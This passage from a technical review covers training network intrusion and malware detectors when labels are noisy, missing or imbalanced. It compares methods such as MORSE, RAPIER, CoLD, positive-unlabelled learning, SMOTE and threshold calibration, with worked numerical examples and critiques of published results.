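### Treating suspect labels as missing

Throwing away a suspect example also throws away its features, which are still correct. MORSE, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, discards only the label. It adapts FixMatch, a technique for training image classifiers on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled pictures:

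1. Train a network on all the data for a few epochs.
2. Within each class, keep the labels of the 15% of examples with the lowest loss. Treat every other example as unlabelled.
3. Change a few features of each unlabelled example by copying in values from other examples. If the network is confident about the class of the result, use that class as a temporary label.
4. Change many more features of the same example, and train the network to give it the temporary label anyway.
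5. Divide the examples again at the start of each epoch. Late in training, give small classes more weight in the loss.

Selecting within each class prevents common families from crowding out all of a rare family's labels. Keeping only 15% is cautious. In tests with 60% of the labels wrong, accuracy dropped sharply once MORSE kept more than about 35%.

Wu and colleagues also used 21,389 Android apps, with one antivirus engine's verdicts as the noisy labels and the majority vote of all engines as the correct ones. By that standard, 47.5% of the training labels were wrong. The test sets had 100 examples per class. All figures are percentages:

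| Training method | Windows: accuracy | Windows: recall on Locky | Android: accuracy | Android: recall on Dnotua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 2.7 |
| Co-teaching+ | 87.4 | 2.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, with class weights | 93.8 | 55.7 | 77.3 | 20.8 |
| MORSE without class weights | 92.5 | 36.5 | 74.6 | 5.2 |
| MORSE | 94.2 | 65.3 | 79.8 | 27.7 |

None of the eight existing methods was more accurate than ordinary training on the Windows files. On the Android apps, three of them did slightly better on at least one measure. MORSE did better than ordinary training on both datasets. With only correct labels, ordinary training reached 95.0% on Windows and 80.0% on Android, so MORSE recovered about half of the performance lost to wrong labels on Windows and nearly all of it on Android.

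Class weights alone account for roughly two-thirds of MORSE's gain on each dataset, and without them MORSE did worse than ordinary training on the Windows files. Much of the apparent damage from wrong labels therefore came from class imbalance, or from the two together. Wu and colleagues report that older methods still did worse than MORSE when given class weights too, so MORSE's treatment of suspect labels also seems to help, though it made each epoch take nearly four times as long.

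The Android result needs some caution because the "correct" labels are antivirus votes, which Joyce and colleagues found to be often wrong about Windows malware families. A high score on the Android apps means that MORSE can use one engine's verdicts to reproduce the consensus of many, which is useful, but it doesn't show that MORSE can find the true family.

### Cleaning labels from the traffic itself

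If labels are bad enough, even the early epochs of training may be misleading. Several systems for network traffic therefore first learn to describe flows without the labels, then compare the labels with the result.

RAPIER, from Qing and colleagues, corrects labels by using the fact that benign traffic clusters more tightly than malicious traffic. Given 1,000 training flows, a network compresses the packet lengths of each flow into 32 numbers from which it can rebuild them. A second model learns how densely the flows labelled benign are packed in each region of this 32-dimensional space. RAPIER takes the 500 flows in the densest regions, keeps the 250 that are closest together, and labels them benign. It labels as malicious the 250 flows farthest from that group. Seven ordinary classifiers trained on these two groups then vote on the labels of the other 500. Finally, RAPIER generates artificial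 flows to fill gaps in the data and trains its detector with Co-teaching to limit the effect of any remaining label errors.

With 45% of the labels wrong at the start, this method corrected 77% of the errors on one public dataset and 67% on another. The share of labels still wrong afterwards averaged 8.5% on the first dataset and 15.8% on the second, and hardly depended on how many were wrong at the start. If only 10% of the second dataset's labels were wrong, the method might therefore add more errors than it removed.

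By design, RAPIER also labels a quarter of the training flows malicious. That is reasonable in these experiments, where half of the flows really were malicious. In the worked example, it would label 250,000 flows malicious when there are only 1,000 attacks. Someone would have to build a balanced training set first, which requires fairly good labels.

The large average improvements that Qing and colleagues report are also less impressive than they seem, because the averages include several weak competitors, one of which had an F1 score of about 0.17. A detector that flagged every flow would score the same, since the test sets contained ten benign flows for every malicious one. With 30% of the labels wrong, a traffic classifier trained with Co-teaching scored 0.71 on the second dataset, compared with 0.79 for RAPIER. The difference was much larger on the first dataset, where the classifier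 scored 0.23 and RAPIER scored 0.78.

MCRe (Yuan, Gou and colleagues, 2023) also works from a learned description of the flows. It looks for a reliable centre for each class and measures how far each flow lies from the centres. Yang and colleagues say it removes flows that don't fit their label, while Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026), in *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, say it reassigns them to the class they most resemble. A correctly labelled but unusual attack is at risk of being removed or relabelled because it lies far from the centre of its own class.

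Yang and colleagues designed CoLD to reduce this risk by looking at each flow in several ways:

1. Put features that rise and fall together next to one another, then divide them into overlapping subsets. Four subsets worked best on MALTLS-22.
2. Train a network, without labels, to produce similar descriptions from different subsets of the same flow, and to rebuild the whole flow from any one of them.
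3. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which represents the descriptions as a set of overlapping clouds, with one cloud for each class.
4. Assign each subset of a flow to the most likely cloud. This gives four votes on the flow's class.
5. Keep the flow only if all four votes match its recorded label, then train the final detector on the flows that remain.

Requiring every subset to agree makes it hard for a wrong label to pass, but it also rejects some correct ones. If each vote on a correctly labelled flow were right 95% of the time, and the votes were independent, 81% of such flows would pass. For a rare attack on which each vote was right 70% of the time, only 24% would pass. The real losses should be smaller, because the subsets share most of their features and their votes are therefore far from independent. Still, the rule rejects the largest share of correct labels in the classes that the mixture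 describes worst, and those will often be the rare ones.

### How the methods compare

Yang and colleagues compared these methods, apart from RAPIER, in the experiments on CIC-IDS2017 and MALTLS-22 described earlier. The figures below are macro F1 scores, in per cent, with the same share of attacks and benign flows mislabelled:

| Method | CIC-IDS2017: 0% wrong | 20% | 60% | MALTLS-22: 0% wrong | 20% | 60% |
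|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Teaching+ | 99.7 | 99.4 | 6.6 | 91.1 | 89.2 | 3.5 |
| MORSE | 98.5 | 90.3 | 72.1 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 74.7 |
| MCRe | 98.9 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 86.1 |
| CoLD | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 88.8 |

On CIC-IDS2017, Co-Teaching+ still scored 98.2% at 40% noise and collapsed only at higher rates. Past 50%, as in the tests of ACID and CLEID, "benign" is the most common label for every attack type, so the wrong labels have the lowest loss. A detector that called every flow benign would score about 5.5% on this test set, so at 60% noise Co-Teaching+ had learned to do almost nothing else.

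MCRe and CoLD probably keep working because they compare each flow with a description of the whole class. Suppose 60% of botnet flows are labelled benign but no benign flows are labelled botnet. Every flow labelled botnet is then still botnet traffic, so a centre computed from those flows is in the right place, and the mislabelled botnet flows lie close to it. In the tests with 60% one-sided noise, CoLD scored 95.4% on CIC-IDS2017 and MCRe scored 83.3%.

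One-sided noise is also the case where loss correction should work well, since a lower threshold can repair much of the damage, but Yang and colleagues left it out of their comparison. They gave MORSE the true noise rate, which CoLD doesn't need, so they could fairly have added a version of Co-Teaching+ or ordinary training with known error rates. Without it, we can't tell how much of CoLD's advantage above 50% comes from its cleaning and how much from the other methods using the wrong threshold.

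At more ordinary noise levels, CoLD's advantage depends on the dataset. On CIC-IDS2017 with 20% of the labels wrong, Co-Teaching+ and CoLD were level. On MALTLS-22 with 40% wrong, CoLD led by 92% to 75%. When Yang and colleagues switched off the filtering step, CoLD still scored 86%, so learning the descriptions without labels explains a good part of that lead.

CoLD's results also depend on its settings. On MALTLS-22, the results ranged from 82% to 92% as Yang and colleagues varied the number of subsets and how much they overlapped, and the comparison uses the best combination. On enterprise logs with 40% symmetric noise, adding CoLD with the best of nine combinations raised the Flash detector's score from 79.5% to 84.9% and the Argus detector's from 81.8% to 87.8%. The worst combinations gave 80.5% and 81.8%, little or no better than leaving CoLD out. An engineer with no clean labels to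 test on couldn't tell which combination to use.

Zhao and colleagues study a harder version of the problem, in which a detector must learn a new attack from a handful of examples, so one wrong label distorts what it learns about the whole class. Their NAFN system removes suspect examples of the new attack and replaces them with artificial ones, generated using statistics from known attacks. When 10% to 50% of the new labels were wrong, its F1 scores on new attacks were up to 52% higher than those of the same system without cleaning. The 52% figure is a best case, but it suggests that filtering can help even small classes if the detector already has a good description of other traffic.

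### Random flips and real mistakes

A weakness of most of these results is that researchers created the errors by flipping labels at random. Random errors are easy to find because most similar events still have correct labels. A real labelling source tends to mislabel whole groups of similar events. The detector then learns the wrong label as an ordinary pattern, so a filter tends to keep these errors, as confident learning did with the scanned documents in RVL-CDIP.

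Some evidence supports the objection. In the Windows test by Wu and colleagues, where the label errors came from real antivirus verdicts, none of the eight methods improved overall accuracy. *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) reports that MalWhiteout, a leading method for cleaning Android malware labels, works well on random errors but less well on errors that arise when labellers miss new malware variants.

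But artificial noise is only part of the explanation, because class imbalance can also make these methods fail. Wu and colleagues also flipped labels at random in a third malware collection, and most of the eight methods did no better there when some families were 20 or 100 times smaller than others. Their realistic errors were also harsher than usual, since any file with a dissenting vendor got a wrong label. A majority vote would have kept many of the correct labels.

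Qing and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. They relabelled benign flows as malicious if the domain was not on a list of the million most popular sites, and relabelled all flows from one chosen malware type as benign, as might happen if a company had no intelligence on it. RAPIER's average F1 scores on three datasets were 0.80, 0.80 and 0.87, close to its results with random flips. A random forest that learned directly from the labels lost 30% on average. The mislabelled malware still looked unlike benign traffic, so RAPIER, which examined the traffic before the labels, could recover it. This would not help against an attacker who closely imitates normal traffic. The training sets were also artificially balanced again.

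### Choosing a method

An audit should come first because it shows which labels are wrong as well as how many.

Relabelling by hand is the best choice whenever the class is small. At one minute per flow, checking all 1,799 flows labelled attack in the worked example would take about 30 hours, and the automated methods are unlikely to do as well. Relabelling by hand is also worth doing for rare attack types, which filters are most likely to delete, and for the test set, because without trusted labels there is no way to know whether a method has helped.

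Loss correction suits label errors that are too numerous to check and are spread evenly within each class, if the scores will be used as probabilities. In the worked example, after an analyst has cleaned the attack labels, *b* is 0 and *a* is still 0.2. The detector's scores are then 0.8 times the true probabilities, so the only correction still needed is to divide them by 0.8.

Filtering out examples with suspect labels is worth trying when tens of per cent of the labels are wrong, every class has plenty of examples, and the classes look clearly different. Filtering within each class is safer, as is treating suspect examples as unlabelled instead of deleting them. The engineer should compare the result with ordinary training with class weights, and count how many hand-confirmed attacks the filter rejected.

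None of these methods is reliable if the labelling source misses an entire kind of attack. In that case, a benign label means only that no rule fired, and during training it shouldn't count as proof that a flow is harmless.

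## Training a detector when many attacks are unlabelled

Security teams often have a list of confirmed attacks and a much larger volume of traffic that nobody has examined. Positive-unlabelled learning treats the labels on the list as correct and everything else as unknown. In the worked example, once an analyst has removed the false attack labels, there are 800 known attacks and another 200 hidden among 999,200 unlabelled flows.

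### Estimating how many attacks are missing

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that every attack has the same chance, *c*, of getting a label, whatever its features. In the terms used so far, *c* is 1 − *a*. A flow with features *x* has a label only if it is an attack and the labelling source caught it, so

P(labelled | *x*) = *c* × P(attack | *x*).

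An ordinary detector trained to separate the labelled attacks from all other flows learns the left-hand side. This is the earlier noise formula with *b* = 0, so the ranking of flows doesn't change, and dividing each score by *c* recovers the true probability. With *c* = 0.8, a score of 0.4 means a 50% chance that the flow is an attack.

Elkan and Noto add a way to estimate *c* without looking for hidden attacks. If a flow is certain to be an attack, its score is its chance of having a label. The average score of labelled attacks held out from training should therefore be close to *c*. In the worked example that average would be 0.8, and 800/0.8 gives the correct total of 1,000 attacks. The random audit described earlier would need about 320,000 checks for even a rough estimate. On artificial data with a true *c* of 0.2, Elkan and Noto estimated it as 0.193 from only 20 held-out examples.

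The shortcut works only if attacks never look like benign traffic. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call this assumption unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. It is especially doubtful for rare attacks, because even if only a small share of benign traffic resembles them, that share can outnumber them. Suppose the real attacks look so much like benign traffic that their features imply, on average, only a 50% chance of being an attack. The held-out scores then average 0.4, and the estimated total doubles to 2,000. The scores must also be accurate probabilities, which many kinds of model produce only after further adjustment.

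Elkan and Noto also use *c* to reweight the training data. Of 1,000 flows with a score of 0.4, 500 are attacks and 400 of those have labels, so 100 of the 600 unlabelled flows are attacks. Each of the 600 goes into training twice, once as an attack with weight 1/6 and once as a benign flow with weight 5/6. They tested both approaches on a protein database. They had already searched 4,906 unlabelled records by hand and found 348 that belonged in the database. Both approaches did better than the best earlier method.

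### When only familiar attacks get labels

Detection rules don't label attacks at random. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 attacks are of familiar kinds, and the rules catch 95% of these but only 20% of the 200 unfamiliar ones. The rules then label 760 + 40 = 800 attacks, so the overall *c* is still 0.8.

Of the 800 labelled attacks, 760 are now familiar ones, which score 0.95, and 40 are unfamiliar ones, which score 0.2. Even if every attack is easy to tell from benign traffic, the average score on held-out labelled attacks is (760 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.2)/800 = 0.9125. Dividing 800 by this average gives an estimate of about 877 attacks in total, which misses most of the unlabelled ones. An unfamiliar attack gets a corrected probability of 0.2/0.9125, or 22%, although every flow like it is an attack.

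If the rules catch all the familiar attacks and none of the unfamiliar ones, the held-out average is 1. The method then estimates that there are no hidden attacks and scores the unfamiliar ones zero, so an engineer would see no sign of the error.

One remedy is to estimate a separate labelling probability for each event. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes existing methods as either needing these probabilities or making overly restrictive assumptions, and proposes a weaker assumption. But if a kind of traffic has never been labelled as an attack, any method needs evidence beyond the labels to infer that it is malicious.

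### The non-negative risk estimator

Kiryo and colleagues work with the loss directly. They need the average loss on benign traffic, but they have no flows known to be benign. They can get it by subtraction:

benign traffic's share of the loss = (average loss if all traffic is treated as benign) − (base rate) × (average loss if known attacks are treated as benign).

The first term wrongly counts every attack as benign, and the second removes that error. This method uses the known attacks to represent the hidden ones, so it also relies on the labelled attacks being a random sample of all attacks.

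The subtraction lets a large network push the estimated loss on benign traffic below zero by memorising the known attacks. Suppose it gives each of the 800 known attacks a score of 0.999999 and every other flow, including the 200 hidden attacks, a score near zero. With the logarithmic loss used earlier, treating one known attack as benign gives a loss of 13.8. Averaged over a million flows, the 800 add 0.0110 to the first term. The second term subtracts 0.001 × 13.8 = 0.0138, the amount for 1,000 attacks with similar scores, so the estimate is about −0.003. A real loss can't be negative, but training will keep lowering the estimate.

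Kiryo and colleagues replace any negative estimate with zero. In practice, when the estimate for a small batch of data falls below zero, their algorithm takes a step that raises it. They tested this on four datasets with 1,000 known positives in each, and the limit prevented the overfitting that occurred without it on all four. On three of the four, their method also beat ordinary training on the same positives plus a few hundred labelled negatives.

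The engineer has to supply the base rate. Kiryo and colleagues tried values up to 20% too low or too high, and the low ones generally did more harm. In the worked example, an engineer might be tempted to count only the 800 known attacks, which makes the base rate 20% too low. The subtraction then cancels only the known attacks, so every hidden attack still counts as benign, as in ordinary training. The earlier audit's range for *a*, 5% to 42%, implies between about 840 and 1,380 attacks, so the error in the base rate could be larger than the 20% tested.

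Positives made up 40% to 50% of each of the four datasets, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works when attacks make up 0.1% of the data. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the estimator to imbalanced classes and to positives that are hard to separate from the rest.

### Hidden attacks in "normal" training data

Anomaly detectors use no attack labels, but hidden attacks in their training data can do even more damage, for example by making the threshold too high. Suppose 1% of the training events are attacks, and the detector scores all of them higher than any benign event. If a team sets the threshold to flag the top 0.1% of its training data, the detector will catch only a tenth of such attacks.

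Contamination can also worsen a detector's ranking of events. If a nearest-neighbour detector scores each event by its distance to the fifth-closest training event, five similar attacks in the training data are enough to make the next one look normal. An autoencoder, a network that compresses each event and tries to rebuild it, normally rebuilds attacks poorly because it was not trained on them. If the training data contain attacks, it learns to rebuild those too, and the error that should have raised an alarm shrinks.

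Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They added attack readings to the normal training data of 11 detectors, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its original size. They also tried adding small random errors to normal readings, which did little harm. The table gives F1 scores for six of the detectors:

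| Detector | What it measures | Clean training data | Worst result with contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with the 20 nearest readings | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
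| Principal component analysis | Error in rebuilding from a linear summary | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Attacks make up about 12% of the data, so flagging every reading would score about 0.22. The two neighbour-based detectors in the table ended up no better than that. Most of the drop in scores came at low levels of contamination. With 1% of randomly chosen attack readings, the sequence autoencoder fell to 0.44, the local outlier factor to 0.40 and nearest neighbours to 0.34. Principal component analysis summarises the whole dataset at once, so a small number of attacks hardly changes that summary.

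Ozbek and colleagues made the test easier for the detectors by resetting every threshold using clean, labelled data that a real plant might not have. But for most of the detectors, they split the readings at random, which probably made the test too hard, because readings from the same attack, taken close together, could end up in both the training and test data. Hidden attacks would do less harm to a nearest-neighbour detector if they differed from the attacks it later had to detect.

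On network traffic, the harm from unlabelled attacks in the training data depends heavily on the dataset. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (Kamiguchi and Nishio, 2026) tested Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal events close to a central point and scores new events by their distance from it. With 10% contamination, its F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on TON IoT and from 0.88 to 0.59 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Flood and colleagues found attack stages labelled benign in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so even the "clean" training data may have held some attacks. Ten per cent contamination is also high for many networks. Kamiguchi and Nishio cite a Nokia report that estimates monthly infections at about 0.1% of connected devices, though a few infected devices can produce a lot of traffic.

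### Removing the hidden attacks or pushing them away

The simplest defence is to train a detector, discard the highest-scoring training events and train again. The difficulty is knowing how many to discard. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, avoid having to guess by looking at how an autoencoder's results change early in training:

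1. Train the autoencoder for only ten rounds, before it has had time to memorise the attacks.
2. After each round, measure how similar each event is to its rebuilt version.
3. Calculate how much that similarity jumps about from round to round.
4. Use an isolation forest to find events with unusual values, and remove them.

Any detector can then be trained on the cleaned data. On one intrusion dataset, the average F1 score of an autoencoder rose from 0.60 to 0.70, but on three other security datasets it didn't change. Masakuna and colleagues report an average gain of 11.2% over all their detectors and datasets. It is less clear which datasets gained most, because the paper's two results tables give different figures for several detectors. The method performed poorly once attacks exceeded about 23% of the training data.

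It also removed some normal events, even from clean data, though it kept at least 90% of them. In the worked example, a 10% loss would mean discarding almost 100,000 benign flows to remove at most 1,000 attacks. The discarded flows would tend to be unusual ones, such as those from a monthly backup, and the detector might then raise an alarm at every backup.

*Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu et al., 2022) presents a method that keeps suspicious events and learns from them. The method alternates between using the current detector to pick out likely anomalies in the training data and updating the detector. The update uses one loss that makes the remaining events look more normal and another that makes the likely anomalies look less normal. Qiu and colleagues report significant gains on images, tables and video.

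The method did not help in Kamiguchi and Nishio's tests, scoring 0.92 on TON IoT and 0.59 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, about the same as unprotected Deep SVDD. Kamiguchi and Nishio have a competing method, and they tested an adapted version of this one. They describe it as generating artificial anomalies, which doesn't match Qiu and colleagues' own account, so the poor result may reflect the adaptation. More generally, if the first detector already treats the hidden attacks as normal, the suspects will be the wrong events.

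Kamiguchi and Nishio's own system scored 0.97 and 0.82 on the same two datasets. It trains a copy of the detector at each of 100 network gateways and averages the copies, leaving out the group that differs most from the shared model. This works when the infected devices sit behind a few gateways. In the test, all the attacks were at about 20 gateways, where they made up half of the traffic.

A few confirmed attacks can also help. Deep SAD, described in a survey by Jiang and colleagues, extends Deep SVDD by penalising known attacks for being close to the centre. In simplified form, an unlabelled event at distance *d* adds *d*² to the loss and a known attack adds 1/*d*². At a distance of 0.1, the unlabelled event adds 0.01 and the known attack adds 100, so a handful of labels can outweigh many hidden attacks of the same kind. Engineers must choose how much weight to give the labels, with few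 spare attacks to test the choice on. Too much weight can make the detector overfit to the known attacks. Training still treats hidden attacks of other kinds as ordinary unlabelled events and pulls them towards the centre.

### When alerts become the next labels

Many detectors need regular retraining because traffic changes, and the easiest new labels to get are the detector's own alerts. *Risks of Using Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) warns that missed attacks are then labelled benign, and that errors can lead to more errors. The abstract gives no measurements, but the example with familiar and unfamiliar attacks shows how this could happen.

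In the first round, the rules label 95% of the familiar attacks and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector trained on these labels scores familiar attacks at 0.95 and unfamiliar ones at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 800 familiar attacks and none of the 200 unfamiliar ones. If its alerts become the next labels, the number of labelled unfamiliar attacks falls from 40 to zero, and the next detector scores them at zero. Neither metric reveals this change, because the overall missed-attack rate is 20% in both rounds and the detector's recall, measured against its own alerts, is now 100%.

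Checking the alerts removes false alarms from the labels but can't restore the missing attacks. Positive-unlabelled learning and confidence-based filters, two of the mitigations discussed in *Risks of Using Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, wouldn't help much here. The estimate of *c* used in positive-unlabelled learning is now 1, and a filter that keeps only confident predictions would keep the unfamiliar attacks as benign, since the detector scores them at zero. An anomaly detector has a similar problem if a team retrains it on all the traffic that raised no alarm.

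To break the loop, analysts have to review some flows chosen independently of the detector's score. Jiang and colleagues describe systems that choose which events to show an expert, including one designed to show as many true anomalies as possible within a fixed number of checks. This uses the expert's time efficiently, but the expert may never see an attack that scores like ordinary traffic. Sampling at random from the unflagged flows gives each one some chance of review.

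Randomly checking unflagged flows is unlikely to find a hidden attack on any given day. Suppose a million flows arrive each day, including 200 unfamiliar attacks, and an analyst checks 500 random unflagged flows. At one minute per flow, this takes more than eight hours a day and finds one hidden attack every ten days on average. But the first find can lead to many more labels, because the analyst can search for similar flows and may uncover most of the group. After 90 days, the random checks would have found about nine attacks, enough to estimate that between roughly 90 and 380 are missed each day. This estimate doesn't depend on the detector's scores, but it does depend on the analyst recognising unfamiliar attacks.

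## Training a detector when attacks are rare

Even after a team has found as many hidden attacks as it can, it will still have far more benign events than attacks. The term for this, class imbalance, covers three different problems, each with its own remedy.

### Three problems with one name

A detector may have too few attacks to learn from, whatever their share of the data. The 72 web-attack flows available for training in the cleaned CIC-IDS2017 would be too few even in a training set with only 72 benign flows. The only fix is to get more attack examples, by launching attacks in a testbed, searching for flows similar to confirmed attacks, or using attack data from another network.

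A detector's threshold may also be wrong for the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms. Most software sets it to 0.5 by default. When attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, few flows have more than a 50% chance of being attacks, so a detector with accurate scores may hardly ever raise an alarm. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated medical data in which 1% of patients had the condition and found a median recall of 0% at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold solves this without retraining.

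Finally, the training data may contain a different mix of classes from the traffic the detector will monitor. *BARS* (2026) notes that published intrusion benchmarks range from mostly benign to mostly attacks. CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset of denial-of-service floods, has more than 50 million attack records and fewer than 57,000 benign ones. A detector trained on it scores traffic as if almost all of it were attacks, so its scores need adjusting to the base rate of attacks on the real network.

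### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a false alarm costs *F* and a missed attack costs *M*. If a flow has a probability *p* of being an attack, raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. An alarm is worth raising when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm wastes £20 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs £10,000, the alarm threshold should be a predicted attack probability of 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors cost the same. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues give a medical example, in which treating everyone with a risk above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

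The formula needs accurate probabilities. A team limited by the number of alarms it can read needs only a good ranking.

### Class weights, resampling and focal loss

Class weights multiply the loss on each example by a number that depends on its class. A common choice, which *ST-GAT* (2026) describes for intrusion detection, makes the weight inversely proportional to the size of the class:

weight = *N*/(*C* × *N*ᶜ),

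where *N* is the number of examples, *C* the number of classes and *N*ᶜ the number of examples in the class. With correct labels, the 1,000 attacks in the worked example would get a weight of 500 and the benign flows a weight of about 0.5. One attack would then count as much as 999 benign flows.

Undersampling balances the classes by discarding benign events at random. It makes training faster, but it can remove whole kinds of benign traffic. If a monthly backup produces 500 flows and the engineer keeps one benign flow in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that no backup flow remains.

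Oversampling copies the attacks instead. Copying each attack 999 times has much the same effect as the class weights above, and it adds no information about what attacks look like.

SMOTE tries to avoid exact copies by creating artificial attacks. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced it in 2002 in *SMOTE*. It works like this:

1. Take a real attack, with features *x*.
2. Find its nearest neighbours among the other attacks, usually five, and choose one at random, with features *y*.
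3. Choose a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Create a new attack with features *x* + λ(*y* − *x*).

If one attack lasts 2 seconds and sends 1,000 bytes, another lasts 4 seconds and sends 5,000, and λ is 0.25, the artificial attack lasts 2.5 seconds and sends 2,000 bytes. The method assumes that anything between two attacks is also an attack. It works best with continuous features. Port 51, for example, is halfway between port 22, used for remote login, and port 80, used for web traffic, but it is unrelated to either use.

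Focal loss leaves the data alone and reduces the loss on examples that the detector already classifies well. For an event with score *s*, it is

−(1 − *s*)^γ ln *s* if the label is "attack", and −*s*^γ ln(1 − *s*) if the label is "benign".

A larger γ reduces the loss on easy examples more. With γ = 1.5, the loss on a benign flow with a score of 0.01 falls to a thousandth of its usual value, while the loss on an attack with a score of 0.1 falls by only 15%. The many easy benign flows therefore have less influence on training.

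### Correcting the scores afterwards

Balancing the training data makes the scores too high for real traffic, but after undersampling the correction is simple. The odds of an attack are the number of attacks divided by the number of benign flows. If the engineer keeps a fraction *k* of the benign flows, the odds among any group of similar flows rise by a factor of 1/*k*. So

true odds = *k* × the model's odds,

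or, written with probabilities, *p* = *ks*/(*ks* + 1 − *s*).

In the worked example, *k* = 0.001 leaves 999 benign flows and 1,000 attacks. The scores then mean:

| Model's score | Model's odds | True odds | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.099 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.999 | 50% |

An analyst who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of an attack therefore overestimates the chance by a factor of about 100. The top row also shows that, after balancing, a threshold of 0.5 flags every flow with more than a 0.1% chance of being an attack. That makes sense only if a missed attack costs about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The engineer has chosen this ratio by accident, because it comes from the base rate rather than the actual costs.

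If training used class weights or duplicated flows, the engineer corrects the model's odds by dividing them by the weight of an attack relative to a benign flow. If the benchmark has an unrealistic mix of attacks and benign flows, the engineer multiplies the model's odds by the odds of an attack in deployment and divides by the odds in training. For example, if 67.5% of the training flows are attacks, as in the version of CIC-IDS2017 that Yang and colleagues used, a score of 0.9 corresponds to about a 0.4% chance of an attack on a network where 0.1% of flows are attacks. This correction assumes that attacks and benign flows look the same in training and deployment, which is doubtful for testbed data.

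The formula doesn't work for SMOTE. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) explains that SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. The alternative is to recalibrate by fitting a curve from scores to observed frequencies on held-out data with the natural class mix.

### The case for resampling

Intrusion-detection papers often recommend resampling. For example, *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) builds SMOTE and the related method ADASYN into an automated detector and describes the artificial attacks as high-quality samples. But the measured gains can be small. *Improving IoT Intrusion Detection Through SMOTE-Based Oversampling and Extended Multi-Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that SMOTE raised F1 from 0.9963 to 0.9989 on one dataset. One class grew from 115 training examples to 47,931, or more than 400 artificial examples for each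 real one.

Shanmugam, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2024), in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Intrusion Detection*, tested five ordinary classifiers with four kinds of resampling, along with six methods designed for imbalanced data, on subsets of CIC-DDoS2019. Every F1 score was above 0.98, but the results include no ordinary classifier trained without resampling, so they can't show whether resampling or the six other methods improved detection. Benign traffic was the rare class in these subsets, with up to about 1,000 attacks for each benign flow. If attacks are the positive class, a detector that flagged everything at that ratio would have an F1 of 0.9995. The paper describes ten-fold cross-validation but doesn't specify whether resampling took place inside each fold.

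Stronger evidence for SMOTE comes from outside security. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Kovács that covered 104 datasets and four types of model. SMOTE raised the average AUC for all four, including a support vector machine (from 0.857 to 0.900) and a decision tree (from 0.812 to 0.881). These models are fairly weak by current standards, and Kovács did not compare SMOTE with class weights or a tuned threshold.

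Neural networks train on small batches, which is also a practical reason to put more attacks in each batch. When 0.1% of flows are attacks, fewer than a quarter of random batches of 256 flows contain one. Adding attacks could make training steadier, even if the engineer then has to correct the scores.

### What happens when the threshold is tuned

Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, tested whether resampling does anything that a better threshold wouldn't, using 73 datasets and seven types of model. They split each dataset into training (60%), validation (20%) and test (20%) sets, oversampled only the training set, and repeated each experiment seven times. The table gives average F1 scores. The last three models in the table are gradient-boosted trees, which build many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

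| Model | No resampling, threshold 0.5 | SMOTE, threshold 0.5 | No resampling, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.411 | 0.303 |
| Support vector machine | 0.366 | 0.483 | not possible |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.462 | 0.471 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.487 | 0.482 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.513 | 0.504 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.529 | 0.532 |

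At a threshold of 0.5, SMOTE helped every model. For the boosted trees, tuning the threshold on the validation set helped about as much, and plain copying did about as well as SMOTE. The results were similar for how well the models ranked events, as measured by AUC. CatBoost had the best average AUC, 0.889, and no form of oversampling improved it. SMOTE raised LightGBM's AUC slightly, from 0.868 to 0.879, and the neural network's much more, from 0.673 to 0.804.

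Elor and Averbuch-Elor also found a likely reason for the better results in older papers. When they chose SMOTE's settings by scores on the test data, as some earlier studies had done, SMOTE and its variants clearly improved the ranking. When they chose the settings on validation data instead, most of that advantage disappeared for the strongest models.

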